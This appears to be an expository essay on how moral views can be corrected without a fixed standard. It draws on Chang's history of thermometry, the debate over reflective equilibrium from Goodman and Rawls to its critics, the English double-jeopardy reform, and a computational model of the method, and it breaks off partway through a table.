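# Correcting moral views without a fixed standard, using consequences, omitted perspectives and value conflicts as feedback

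## How a view can be corrected when no fixed standard is available

People sometimes give up moral views they once held without doubt. A father who thought it his duty to beat a disobedient son comes to believe that he wronged the boy. A voter who assumed that women had no place in government later finds that conviction hard to explain, even to himself. Such people usually say that they were mistaken, which is a stronger claim than saying that their tastes changed. It needs support, because a person can also drift from one view to another, or from a better view to a worse one, without correcting anything.

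A proofreader can check a spelling against a dictionary, and a surveyor can check a length against a steel tape. Ethics has no such standard that everybody accepts, so it is unclear how anyone could find out that a moral view is wrong. Moral philosophers have studied how judgments and principles can correct one another, a method called reflective equilibrium. Pragmatists have proposed trying principles out and watching the results, and psychologists have run experiments on what changes people's minds. All of them are interested in feedback, meaning anything that gives a person reason to suspect an error in their moral views. Feedback can be a contradiction among the person's values, a result of acting on those values, or testimony from someone whose perspective the person had left out.

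### Three things a fixed standard could be

A fixed standard is a measure of moral correctness that cannot be revised by the process it judges. Philosophers have understood such standards in very different ways.

One possible fixed standard is a set of moral facts independent of us. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think after reflection, so that slavery was wrong even where every free citizen approved of it. Even if they are right, people may not be able to use these facts to check their views. To compare a belief with the fact, a person would need a way to know the fact without relying on their other moral beliefs, and realists disagree about whether there is one. Constructivists reject such independent facts and hold that moral truth is settled by what follows from the standpoint of agents who value things. People can still be wrong on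 this view, because they can misjudge what follows from their own values.

A fixed standard may instead mean a principle exempt from revision, such as the principle that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. A person who exempts this principle from doubt can use it to correct every other moral view they have. But it may imply something they cannot believe, such as that a sheriff should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. If that can count against the principle, the principle was never exempt; otherwise, its authority has to come from somewhere other than the process of correction. Reflective equilibrium has no place for exempt principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that John Rawls, the political philosopher who named the method, treated even convictions against racial discrimination and religious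 intolerance as only "provisional fixed points". A person may be unable to imagine giving up such a conviction and still accept that it has to withstand examination like any other.

The last candidate is an authority or test that all parties accept, such as a scripture, a court of final appeal, or a vote. It can end a dispute without anyone knowing the moral facts. But it works only for people who accept it, and whether they should accept it is a moral question on which they may change their minds.

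A person can believe in independent moral facts and still admit that no principle is beyond doubt and no authority is generally accepted. Many realists hold roughly this position, so they face the problem of correction along with people who doubt that morality is objective.

### How Regnault chose a thermometer

Physicists once faced a similar difficulty with temperature, as Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Thermometers containing different liquids gave different readings in the same bath. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26. All three agree at 0 and 100, where their makers set them to agree, but at none of the points the notes list in between.

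No one could settle the matter by looking up the true temperature. A thermometer relies on a law that gives the temperature *T* as a function of the liquid's volume *V*, *T* = *f*(*V*). To discover *f* by experiment, one would have to record *V* at a series of known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures would require a thermometer that already worked. Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

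In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometers without settling which fluid follows the true temperature. He tested whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. Two that were sound by ordinary standards but made from different kinds of glass gave different readings in the same bath, because the glass also expands, and different kinds expand differently. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault varied the density of the air inside, so he kept air as his standard and dropped mercury. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating anything as a measurable quantity, since one situation cannot have several incompatible values merely because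 the instruments differ.

This fell well short of proof. Thermometers of one type could agree with each other perfectly and still be wrong every time. The NYU notes point out that Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature, and that he tested comparability only up to about 340°C. He also could not test every way in which two air thermometers might differ. At some point he had to judge that the readings agreed closely enough to support further work.

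Agreement between different methods has much the same limits. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much clay shrank in them, and his critics preferred other methods, whose results contradicted his. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement counts for something, but much less than a check against the true value would.

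Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises the idea, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. People trusted the first thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. They then used thermometers to overrule those feelings. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but the reading on a thermometer there hardly changes.

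Regnault's method depended on two things that ethics may lack. First, he could assume that a bath has only one temperature at a time, so if two readings disagreed, at least one was wrong. Some philosophers hold that a moral question can have more than one acceptable answer, in which case disagreement need not mean error. Second, his thermometers were independent, so one reading did not influence another. People pick up moral judgments from one another, and the inhabitants of a town may agree about right and wrong only because they had the same schooling, just as thermometers calibrated against the same faulty instrument will give matching readings.

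### What a contradiction proves

Within one person's views, at least, the inference from a conflict to an error needs no master instrument. Consider someone who believes three things:

1. It is wrong to kill dogs for food.
2. It is not wrong to kill pigs for food.
3. If it is wrong to kill dogs for food, it is wrong to kill pigs for food.

The person believes the third claim because they know of no morally relevant difference between the animals. Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three, because the first and third imply that killing pigs for food is wrong, which contradicts the second. This person can therefore be certain that at least one of the three beliefs is false without establishing any moral fact. The table lists the possibilities, with claim 3 counted as false only if killing dogs is wrong and killing pigs is not.

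| Suppose that in fact | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing either animal is wrong | true | false | true |
| only killing dogs is wrong | true | true | false |
| killing neither is wrong | false | true | true |
| only killing pigs is wrong | false | false | true |

Every row contains a false claim, but the contradiction doesn't show which row is right. There are three minimal repairs, each of which gives up only one claim. The person can stop believing that it is wrong to kill dogs, stop believing that it is acceptable to kill pigs, or abandon the link between the two cases, ideally by finding a difference that justifies treating them differently. Each repair leaves a consistent pair of beliefs.

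The three pairs contradict one another, however. Claims 1 and 3 imply that killing pigs is wrong, claims 1 and 2 include the claim that it is not, and claims 2 and 3 imply that killing dogs is not wrong either. At most one of these consistent positions can be wholly true, so consistency does not prove that any of them is true. As the last row of the table shows, a person who gives up only one claim may restore consistency and still hold a false belief.

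Some philosophers think that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. They can accept most of this too, as a point about which attitudes a person can coherently combine.

### Four steps in correcting a view

Finding a contradiction is therefore only part of correcting a view. Correction takes four steps: noticing an error, locating it, revising, and judging whether the revision is an improvement. Regnault noticed an error when mercury thermometers disagreed, traced it to the behaviour of the glass, switched to air thermometers, and took their closer agreement as a sign that he had improved the measure.

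Suppose a headmaster believes that pupils who lie should be caned. He may notice a contradiction, because he would think it monstrous to cane a secretary for lying and cannot say why a pupil's age should make the difference. He may learn from the consequences, if the pupils he canes go on to lie more skilfully and no less often. Or a former pupil, whom nobody had asked before, may say that being caned taught him to fear the headmaster but nothing about honesty.

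Any of these gives the headmaster reason to suspect an error, but none shows exactly what it is. Logically, he could remove the contradiction by caning secretaries too. The bad results may come from clumsy use of a sound rule. The former pupil may be untypical or bear a grudge. Together, though, they narrow the possible explanations, because anyone who wants to keep the rule has to find a separate excuse for each.

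Revising the rule is a separate step, and there are usually several possible replacements, such as detention, a talk with the parents, or letting small lies go. Without a fixed standard, judging the replacement is probably the hardest of the four steps, because the headmaster has to judge his new rule by the values he holds at the time, and he may have changed some of those values while revising the rule.

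### Quine's charge and the replies

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and social scientist, compared science to a ship that its crew must rebuild at sea, plank by plank. Rational Realm lists the assumptions behind the image: inquiry has no end in sight, pressures from within science and from society keep requiring adjustments, and no fully secure source outside science supplies those adjustments. Even a report of an observation can be discarded if other observers contradict it or the observer was in no state to see accurately. Neurath's crew do have the advantage that a rotten plank lets in water whatever they believe about it.

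The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who did much to popularize Neurath's image, thought that moral inquiry meets no comparable resistance. In *On the Nature of Moral Values*, his only essay devoted to ethics, Quine (1978) regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, divides this criticism into four claims. The first, about evidence, is that a scientific theory is connected to experience through the events it predicts, while a moral code is connected to it only through the acts people observe. The second, about justification, is that scientists can test a prediction against the independent course of nature, but people can judge an act only by their own moral standards. The third is that truth in science can still be understood partly as correspondence with the world, while truth in ethics can only be a matter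 of how well moral beliefs fit together. The fourth is that ethics lacks the empirical controls that make science objective.

*Quine, Flanagan e a base metodológica da ética* (Machado, 2013) retells an illustration from Roger Gibson, an interpreter and defender of Quine. Two scientists who disagree about whether a vessel contains acid can settle the dispute by dipping litmus paper in it and seeing whether the paper turns red. Two people who disagree about whether an act was wrong have no such test. This contrast has real force when they agree on what someone did but disagree about whether that sort of thing is wrong. It is too sharp when their disagreement depends on facts, such as whether a man who said something untrue knew that it was untrue.

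Quine accepted that if people value something as a means, evidence can show that it does not produce the result they hoped for. He worried about the ultimate ends that remain after all such reasoning, "unreduced, and so unjustified".

Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who shared much of Quine's general outlook, thought that Quine had looked for the evidence in the wrong place. Flanagan (1982), in *Quinean ethics*, located it in the "consequences of the observable moral act", a phrase that Olowoniyi (2019) quotes in *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth*. On this view, practice tests ethical claims as observation tests scientific ones. People keep up truthfulness partly because it tends to further their aims, and the best way to find out whether some part of a theory of the good life is adequate is to live by it. Flanagan also used Quine's own philosophy to answer the charge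 that ethics tests claims with the help of other claims. Quine had taught that scientific statements are tested against experience together and hardly ever singly. If scientists also rely on other claims when they test one, it seems unfair to fault ethics for doing so.

Gibson answered both halves of this argument, as Oyedola and Oyedola (2012) explain in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*. First, he held that Flanagan had overstated Quine's doctrine, since Quine thought that observation reports have empirical content of their own. Second, he held that practice tests only means, so the aims by which Flanagan would measure success remain unsupported. Alican raises the related objection that people sort consequences into good and bad by using values that are not observable.

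Alican's objection is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to, because the value used to judge the consequences need not be the one being tested. The headmaster must care about honesty to be troubled when caning produces liars, but he need not assume that caning is right or wrong. He cannot test all his values at once this way, just as Neurath's crew cannot replace all their planks at once.

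Oyedola and Oyedola accept Gibson's criticisms of Flanagan but still reject the charge. They argue that comparing ethics with natural science is a mistake because the two differ in goals, tasks and methods. Their reply is inadequate because anyone who says that a later moral view corrects an earlier error has to explain how anyone could tell, whatever methods science uses.

Morton White, Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought feelings could supply the missing evidence. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, reconstructs his main example, an argument with three premises: nobody ought to take the life of a human being, a living fetus is a human being, and a woman has taken the life of the fetus she was carrying. It concludes that she has done what she ought not to have done, but she does not feel that she has done wrong. White thought that she might then be justified in rejecting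 the conclusion, and that she would have the same choices as a scientist whose litmus paper turns an unexpected colour. She could give up the principle, deny one of the descriptive premises or, at the extreme, alter the logic. White counted her feeling as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, so moral beliefs could be tested against something besides other moral beliefs.

Quine replied that feelings do not connect with the world in the way that sensations do. Science rests on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which speakers of the language all accept or all reject when they face the same scene. He asked whether "That's outrageous" could be one. Perhaps everyone would condemn certain acts on sight, but people also call many acts outrageous because of background information that other witnesses do not share, so witnesses to the same act do not always agree.

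White answered that this is a matter of degree. Scientists with instruments will say "That's green" because of information that most people lack. Quine later conceded part of the point, accepting that no observation sentence adults use is wholly free of theory. Sinclair concludes that some moral sentences may be observational enough to serve as checkpoints. He suggests "That's bad", which a child can begin to learn from plain cases with a parent's guidance. He does not think White's feelings of obligation can serve this purpose, because they depend heavily on what a person already believes. The woman in the example might have felt differently if she had been sure that she had killed a human being. Such feelings can still support or count against a moral view, along with the person's other beliefs.

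Sinclair's proposal meets Quine's demand for a shared verdict better than it meets the need for independent checks, which Regnault's thermometers illustrate. A child who learns "That's bad" from her parents learns their verdicts along with the words. If a whole town says it at the same moments, everyone may have inherited the same error, like thermometers calibrated against one faulty instrument. She also learns "It's raining" from her parents, but if they teach her badly, getting wet will correct her. It is harder to say what would correct her use of "That's bad". The correction would most likely come from people who learned the words elsewhere, or from the person the act was done to.

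## Reflective equilibrium as mutual adjustment of judgments and principles

A child who learned the word "bad" from her parents may later wonder whether they taught her well, but she can only begin from what she already believes. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) likewise starts from the fact that nobody comes to ethics without convictions. It describes a method in which a person relies on her convictions unless she has a specific reason to doubt them, looks for principles that would explain them, and corrects each in light of the other. The method needs no fixed standard, but critics doubt that it can do more than make the views a person was taught more coherent.

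### Goodman's rules of inference

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955, for logic rather than ethics. He asked what justifies a rule of inference, such as the rule that whatever has held in every observed case will hold in the next. He answered that a rule is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it agrees with the rules they accept. When the two clash, people give up whichever they are less willing to keep.

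A man of forty-nine might reason that he was under fifty on every birthday so far, so he will be under fifty on the next one. Nobody will accept this inference, so the rule behind it needs amending. A gambler who feels that black is due after five reds is tempted by an inference that breaks a rule about independent events. He is unwilling to amend that rule, so he should drop the inference.

Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless. He wrote that the agreement between rules and inferences is "the only justification needed for either". John Rawls published a forerunner of the method in 1951 and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drawing partly on Goodman. Ethics is a harder case because people who are equally calm and well informed disagree about taxation or abortion, whereas almost everyone rejects the birthday inference.

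### Which judgments enter

Rawls counted only considered moral judgments, those a person makes when she has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the answer right. She must know the relevant facts, be calm, and have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. A landlord's view of rent control is suspect because the policy affects his income. Considered judgments can be at any level of generality, from a judgment about one worker's dismissal to the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust.

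He added that a person can discard judgments she makes with hesitation. Philosophers call this the confidence constraint. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected that leaving out some of what a person's moral capacity produces is self-defeating if the aim is to describe that capacity. She will probably reject her hesitant judgments later anyway, but that is no reason to exclude them at the start.

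Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, shows how the confidence constraint can mislead. Suppose that principles P and Q each imply verdicts on the same ten cases. A person accepts all ten of P's verdicts, but hesitantly. She accepts one of Q's with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If hesitant judgments count for nothing, Q has one verdict in its favor and P has none. A crude calculation, which is not Knight's, shows how odd this is. Give the certain verdict a weight of 1 and each hesitant verdict a weight of *c*. Then P is ahead whenever 10*c* > 1, that is, whenever a hesitant judgment deserves more than a tenth of the weight of a certain one. The confidence constraint sets *c* at zero. Knight allows that the one firm conviction may outweigh the ten weak ones, but he wants the person to find that out by weighing them.

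Knight's later chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017) gives a political example. Someone is certain that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and less sure that individuals have rights to privacy, to limited detention before trial and to a public hearing. If she discards the less certain judgments, the principle that best fits the rest will permit almost any breach of civil rights.

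This objection matters a good deal for correcting moral views. A person who is about to change her mind may begin with a faint discomfort that counts against one of her firm convictions. The constraint would exclude the discomfort from the evidence but keep the conviction. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested more modestly that confident judgments may be a practical place to begin. Starting there does no harm as long as she later considers her less confident judgments too.

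Knight at first also wanted to exclude judgments that rest on faulty logic or factual mistakes. By 2017 he had dropped this condition too, because people often dispute what counts as a mistake and can settle the matter better with all the relevant theories in view. The drawback is that a calm, disinterested and confident person can introduce a monstrous judgment, so Richard Brandt's objection that confidence is no sign of credibility applies here.

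Accounts of reflective equilibrium differ on whose judgments count. Rawls wrote that, for the purposes of his book, only the reader's judgments and his own counted. The political theorist David Miller replied that people cannot tell whether a judgment of theirs is a considered one by inspecting it alone; they have to see whether others share it and, if not, find out why. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks Rawls himself had a shared activity in mind, since hardly anyone could survey all the relevant considerations alone.

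The philosopher Folke Tersman would go further. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), the introduction to a collection of papers in *Synthese*, reports his proposal that a judgment does not count as considered if the person's equals disagree with it. This seems too strong. If a lone critic of slavery in a slaveholding town considered her neighbours her equals, she would have to set aside the one judgment that could have corrected the rest. Her neighbours would have to set aside their own judgments about slavery only if they considered her an equal, and communities seldom treat people whose perspectives they leave out as equals.

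### What happens at a mismatch

Once she has her judgments, the person looks for principles. A principle fits a judgment about a case if the judgment follows from the principle together with the facts. In symbols, the principle *p* and the facts *F* must entail the judgment *c*:

*p*, *F* ⊢ *c*

Manuel Cordes, in a paper in the *Synthese* collection, stresses the role of *F*. Applying a principle to a case, or judging the case without one, requires some belief about what happened in it.

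In Knight's simplest example of a mismatch, someone believes that lying is always wrong but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. This person can add an exception to the principle or decide that the lie would be wrong after all. Logic alone does not settle which, so the method has them look for further reasons by asking how confident they are of each claim, how many of their other judgments the principle explains, and what independent arguments support it. One exception lets them keep their judgment with little change to the principle, but if they have to add one for every awkward case, the principle will become a list of their opinions.

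In Rawls's own procedure, we imagine people choosing principles of justice in what he called the original position, where they do not know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. If the principles they would choose clash with our considered judgments, we can revise the judgments, but we can also change the description of the original position, so it does not serve as a fixed standard either.

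The process reaches equilibrium when principles and judgments agree. The equilibrium is reflective because the person knows which principles her judgments conform to and where those principles come from. Ideally, she would first examine every principle she might accept and every argument for it. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and his book compares his principles with only a few familiar rivals. Knight advises people who can't examine everything to make the omissions that weaken the justification least, which means still considering the strongest rivals. In practice, then, the process stops when no known alternative does better, and a new case or argument can start it again.

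### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A person could also stop much earlier, once her principles fit her initial judgments after minor adjustments to those judgments. This is narrow reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described but did not recommend. Even a racist could reach it if his views were consistent. The problem, as Knight explains, is that someone who stops here could justify her principles only by pointing to the opinions they summarise.

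In 1979, the American philosopher Norman Daniels turned the wide version into a method for choosing between moral theories. In Cunningham's account, a person seeks coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, moral principles and background theories. She may start with any of them and move between them in any order. The background theories can come from psychology, economics or philosophy itself.

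Daniels gives the nature of persons as one example. Rawls assumed that people are separate in a way that matters morally, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people were less deep. On his view, a gain to you can compensate for a loss to me, much as healthy teeth next year compensate me for an hour at the dentist today. This supports utilitarian principles, which allow such trade-offs between people. Someone who changes her mind about what persons are therefore has a reason to change her view of justice, even if her judgments about particular cases stay the same.

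Kauppinen and Hirvelä follow an imaginary inquirer, Oona, through the whole process as she tries to work out what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward and that others should not interfere with people's economic choices unless those choices do harm. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. She sets aside her belief that the present economic system is unjust because she suspects that this belief comes from envy or ignorance.

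Oona could easily reach a coherent position by keeping determinism, giving up desert and economic freedom, and accepting the principle that resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being. She doesn't, because she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysics. Instead, she adopts a principle close to Rawls's and adjusts her judgments to fit it. She now thinks that hard work *entitles* people to a reward, whether or not they deserve it, and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare rather than provide a good life for everyone.

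Both routes end in coherence. Oona's choice between them depends largely on how far she trusts a theory about causation, and someone who trusts it more might reach a different conclusion. How often this happens is hard to judge from invented examples, so some philosophers have used computer simulations to find out.

### Background theories that only repeat a judgment

Daniels saw that a wide equilibrium can be a narrow one in disguise. A background theory adds support to a principle only if the person has some reason to believe the theory besides the judgments that already support the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with someone who holds four beliefs:

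1. Nobody should be very badly off. (a considered judgment)
2. Justice requires that nobody is very badly off. (a principle)
3. Nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own. (a theory of fairness)
4. Nobody is responsible for their choices. (a theory of free will)

The first belief supports the second directly. The third and fourth seem to support it too, because if nobody is responsible for any choice, nobody should be badly off at all. But this person's only reason for denying responsibility might be the first belief. She might conclude that the destitute never chose to be destitute because she cannot accept that anyone should be. In that case, the fourth belief has no support without the first. The theory of fairness cannot support the principle alone, since it permits destitution that people bring on themselves. The argument from free will therefore adds no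 support beyond the original judgment. It would add some if she denied responsibility because of an argument about causation.

Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires that the judgments supporting a person's principles not also be the ones supporting her background theories. D. W. Haslett objected that this would encourage people to hold back some judgments and introduce them later as if they were new evidence. Knight answers that a judgment that supports the principles counts as supporting them from the start, so nobody can hold it back.

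Michael DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, because a person who invented background theories to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method of reflective equilibrium anyway. This addresses deliberate cheating, but not the case of someone who finds a theory of human nature plausible partly because she likes its moral implications and hasn't noticed their influence.

Daniels also worried that a principle may fit every judgment examined so far only by coincidence, just as "every coin in this purse is silver" may be true without being a law of nature. A well-supported background theory can expose such a coincidence. DePaul would look at more cases instead. Margaret Holmgren suggested combining the two checks, which seems right because more cases will not help much if the same upbringing produced the verdict on each of them.

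### How far a person may move

Philosophers also disagree about how much weight a person's first convictions should keep. Catherine Elgin, who developed Goodman's approach, gives them a presumption in their favour. A set of beliefs can cohere simply because someone ignored whatever did not fit, but convictions they held for separate reasons tie the set to something outside it.

DePaul describes a conservative version of the method, in which a person revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them and always keeps those she was more committed to. He remarks that a machine could perhaps do this, and objects that it assumes people begin with as much of the moral truth as they will ever have. In the radical version he prefers, a reader of Marx or Nietzsche may undergo something like a conversion and reject much of what she believed, even though her earlier views did not conflict. Experiences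 can change her views as legitimately as arguments can. Knight agrees and adds a requirement that people seek out experiences that offset the limits of their upbringing. His example is a white middle-class man watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women.

The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Elgin accepts that new considerations sometimes dislodge old convictions, and Rawls said that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. They still differ over whether an initial conviction should get any benefit of the doubt. It probably should get a little, because a convert who has discarded every judgment she started with has none left to help her tell her conversion from indoctrination. Knight's film is easier to trust than a merely overwhelming experience, because the man learns new facts about other people's lives.

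### The rule against double jeopardy

Cordes finds a real example of the method in English criminal law. Under the old rule against double jeopardy, prosecutors could not retry a person for an offence after an acquittal. In 1991 the Crown Court acquitted William Dunlop of murdering Julie Hogg. He later admitted the killing to a prison nurse, in letters to friends and in a custody hearing, but the rule still prevented prosecutors from retrying him for murder.

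DNA testing added another kind of case. Blood from a murder scene in the early 1980s might have identified no one at the time, but ten years later a laboratory could use the same sample to show with near certainty that an acquitted suspect had been there.

In the notation above, *F* had changed and *p* had not. The rule still implied that acquitted people could not be tried again, but many people who thought carefully about the new cases judged this unjust. Parliament resolved the conflict by revising the rule. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 allowed a second trial for serious offences where there is "new and compelling evidence" and kept the old protection in all other cases.

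A laboratory result can supply a case in which a rule about who may stand trial conflicts with people's judgments, though it cannot contradict the rule itself. Cordes thinks such conflicts are likely to be common, because a principle makes only a few features of a case relevant, here the earlier acquittal, while a person's judgment can respond to any of them. A finding can also create a conflict by changing what a principle implies. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen holds that people are often morally responsible for what they do and that they could not be if determinism were true. If physicists established determinism, his principle would imply that nobody is ever responsible, but his judgments about responsibility would not change. He wrote that he would then probably give up the reasoning behind the principle.

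The change of 2003 may not have been a correction, since a defender of the old rule could have revised her judgment about the new cases instead. The rule protects innocent people from a state that could otherwise keep prosecuting until it won, and she might think this protection justifies letting an occasional murderer escape. Choosing between changing the rule and changing the judgment requires some idea of how prosecutors would use a power to retry people, so a narrow equilibrium would not be enough.

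The two kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. While physical evidence rarely improved after a trial, an absolute rule may have done little harm and may have been right for its time. In that case, DNA testing changed the circumstances rather than exposing an earlier mistake. Dunlop's confession, by contrast, may show that the rule was always flawed. Acquitted people could confess long before anyone could analyse DNA, so if it was unjust to let a confessed murderer go free in 2003, it was probably unjust in 1903. The rule's defenders would then have either missed the flaw or decided to accept it.

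### The charge of emptiness

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reflective equilibrium gives considered judgments far too much authority. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person to save several others, but recoil from pushing a large man off a footbridge to save them. Singer's explanation is that humans have been able to kill by pushing for a million years and by switching trolleys for only about two hundred, so only pushing sets off an old emotional response. He argues that how long a way of killing has existed has no moral importance, and that a moral theory should not try to match reactions that depend on it.

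Tersman replied that wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate Singer's evolutionary account as a background theory. Anyone who accepts the account can revise or exclude the suspect judgments.

Critics see replies of this kind as the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Singer called the method "close to vacuous", because its defenders can accept any criticism as one more thing to consider. Raz concluded that it is not a method at all, because it leaves philosophers with their usual arguments about the merits of various theories. Tristram McPherson objected that it incorporates disputes about how to do moral philosophy without settling them.

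Scanlon agreed that reflective equilibrium lets in every source of justification, but he pointed out that it is incompatible with two positions. One is that some class of judgments or principles is justified in advance on another basis and need not compete with the rest. The other is that people should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. Some philosophers have held views that the method excludes. Brandt and R. M. Hare tried to justify moral principles without it, and Elizabeth Anderson tries to do so with a pragmatist alternative that draws on the history of abolition.

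Singer's disagreement with reflective equilibrium shows that Scanlon is right that the method is not empty. Singer wants to disqualify a whole class of judgments before the weighing begins. In reflective equilibrium, people weigh his argument against the reactions it discredits, and someone who is more confident in the footbridge verdict than in any evolutionary explanation may keep the verdict.

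Raz's objection is harder to answer. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the method requires a person to change something but does not specify what. It helps her notice errors, but to locate them she must rely on whatever arguments she finds convincing. This is a serious limit, but the method is still useful. Double-entry bookkeeping also does not show a merchant which of two conflicting entries is wrong, but merchants who keep only one set of figures miss more mistakes.

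### Attempts to pin the method down

Reflective equilibrium comes in so many forms that it is hard to say whether an objection to it succeeds. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give a scheme for constructing 256 of them. Michael Schmidt, another contributor to the *Synthese* collection, proposes a minimal definition. A person following the method starts from her current beliefs and the theories she thinks relevant, is prepared to revise any belief, considers the widest possible set of beliefs and theories as a whole, and settles on the most plausible system that her time and resources allow. By this definition, even Rawls's restriction to considered judgments is optional.

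Wibren van der Burg, a Dutch legal philosopher, wants a version of reflective equilibrium for people who have to act. He thinks Rawls mixed pragmatism with ideas from Kant, and he removes the Kantian parts. He treats the original position as one aid to thought among many and drops the independence constraint. On his account, moral inquiry has three connected aims: right action, an understanding reliable enough to act on, and the improvement of the inquirer.

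Van der Burg admits all convictions, including weak and religious ones, for a practical reason. A prejudice that someone leaves out of the examination will still affect what she does. For anyone who cares about conduct, this is a stronger argument against the confidence constraint than Knight's ten cases. Admitting every conviction also lets in more errors, so van der Burg relies heavily on later criticism. He recommends unfamiliar theories, new cases and the company of people with different backgrounds, depending on which biases are likely in the matter at hand. He concedes that the result is not certain and that two people following the same steps might reach different results. These limits are much of what Raz complained of, and van der Burg accepts them as a consequence of human fallibility.

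Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun, philosophers at Bern, address a suspicion that remains after the emptiness charge, namely that defenders answer different objections with different versions of the method. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart, Beisbart and Brun collect the main objections, including that the method is too vague, turns bad input into bad output, is too conservative, and is too demanding for real people. They then look for a single version that can withstand all the objections and conclude that there is one.

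Beisbart and Brun defend the method by separating it from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. But Kauppinen and Hirvelä treat the claim that the right kind of coherence is enough for justification as one of the method's two defining features, so by their definition Beisbart and Brun are defending a different method. The difference may matter little in practice, since Kauppinen and Hirvelä themselves suggest that the method is best understood as a way of conducting moral inquiry that helps people understand moral questions and defend their convictions to others. They do not rest its value on showing that those convictions are true.

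## What simulations of reflective equilibrium show

Oona, the inquirer into just distributions of wealth, had two coherent positions to choose from. Critics and defenders of reflective equilibrium argued for decades about how often the method leaves such a choice open, and whether people who start from different convictions tend to end up with the same ones. But they had no version of the method exact enough to test. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplied one by turning the method into rules that a computer can follow, so anyone can now run it thousands of times and count the results.

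### How the model works

The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, each with its negation, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. They may conflict, but she cannot accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool. Its content is those principles and everything that follows from them.

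Account measures how closely the theory's content matches her commitments, systematicity how much she gets out of how few principles, and faithfulness how much of her starting view she has kept. For a pool of *N* sentences, not counting negations, the definitions are:

- account = 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *D* adds 1 for each commitment that contradicts the theory, 1 for each commitment that the theory neither implies nor contradicts, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which she has no view
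- systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *m* the number of sentences in the theory's content
- faithfulness = 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed

The achievement function *Z* combines them:

*Z* = αA · account + αS · systematicity + αF · faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Because of the squares, the penalty for one misfit is small, and each further misfit adds a larger one. New commitments do not reduce faithfulness. The penalty is the same for a commitment that the theory fails to explain as for one that it contradicts. This seems harsh, since many people hold moral convictions that none of their principles explain and see nothing wrong with that.

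A combination of commitments and theory is a global optimum if no other combination has a higher *Z*, given her initial commitments. She is in full equilibrium if she reaches a global optimum and her commitments match the theory's content exactly.

### Why the process stops

The agent begins with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She keeps her commitments and adopts the theory that gives the highest *Z*. Then she keeps that theory and adopts the commitments that give the highest *Z*, and she continues alternating in this way. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither kind of revision changes anything, which Beisbart and colleagues call a fixed point.

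She always reaches a state where she can find no change that raises *Z*. She changes her mind only when the change raises *Z*, so she can never return to a state she has left. The number of states is also finite, because with seven sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments and at most as many theories.

A fixed point may still fall short of the global optimum, because the agent never revises her theory and her commitments at the same time. Similarly, a walker who can move only north–south or east–west may stop on a slope where the only way up is diagonal.

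### Working through a contradiction

The paper's main example has seven sentences. s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. Beisbart and colleagues give the sentences no content, so the table offers one possible reading of them, which relies on ordinary assumptions about what makes people happy. In case B, one of four cases in the paper, the agent starts by accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5. The last two columns show the positions she could reach with a single principle.

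| Sentence | Start | With s1 as principle | With s2 as principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: It is always wrong to lie | no view | accepts | rejects |
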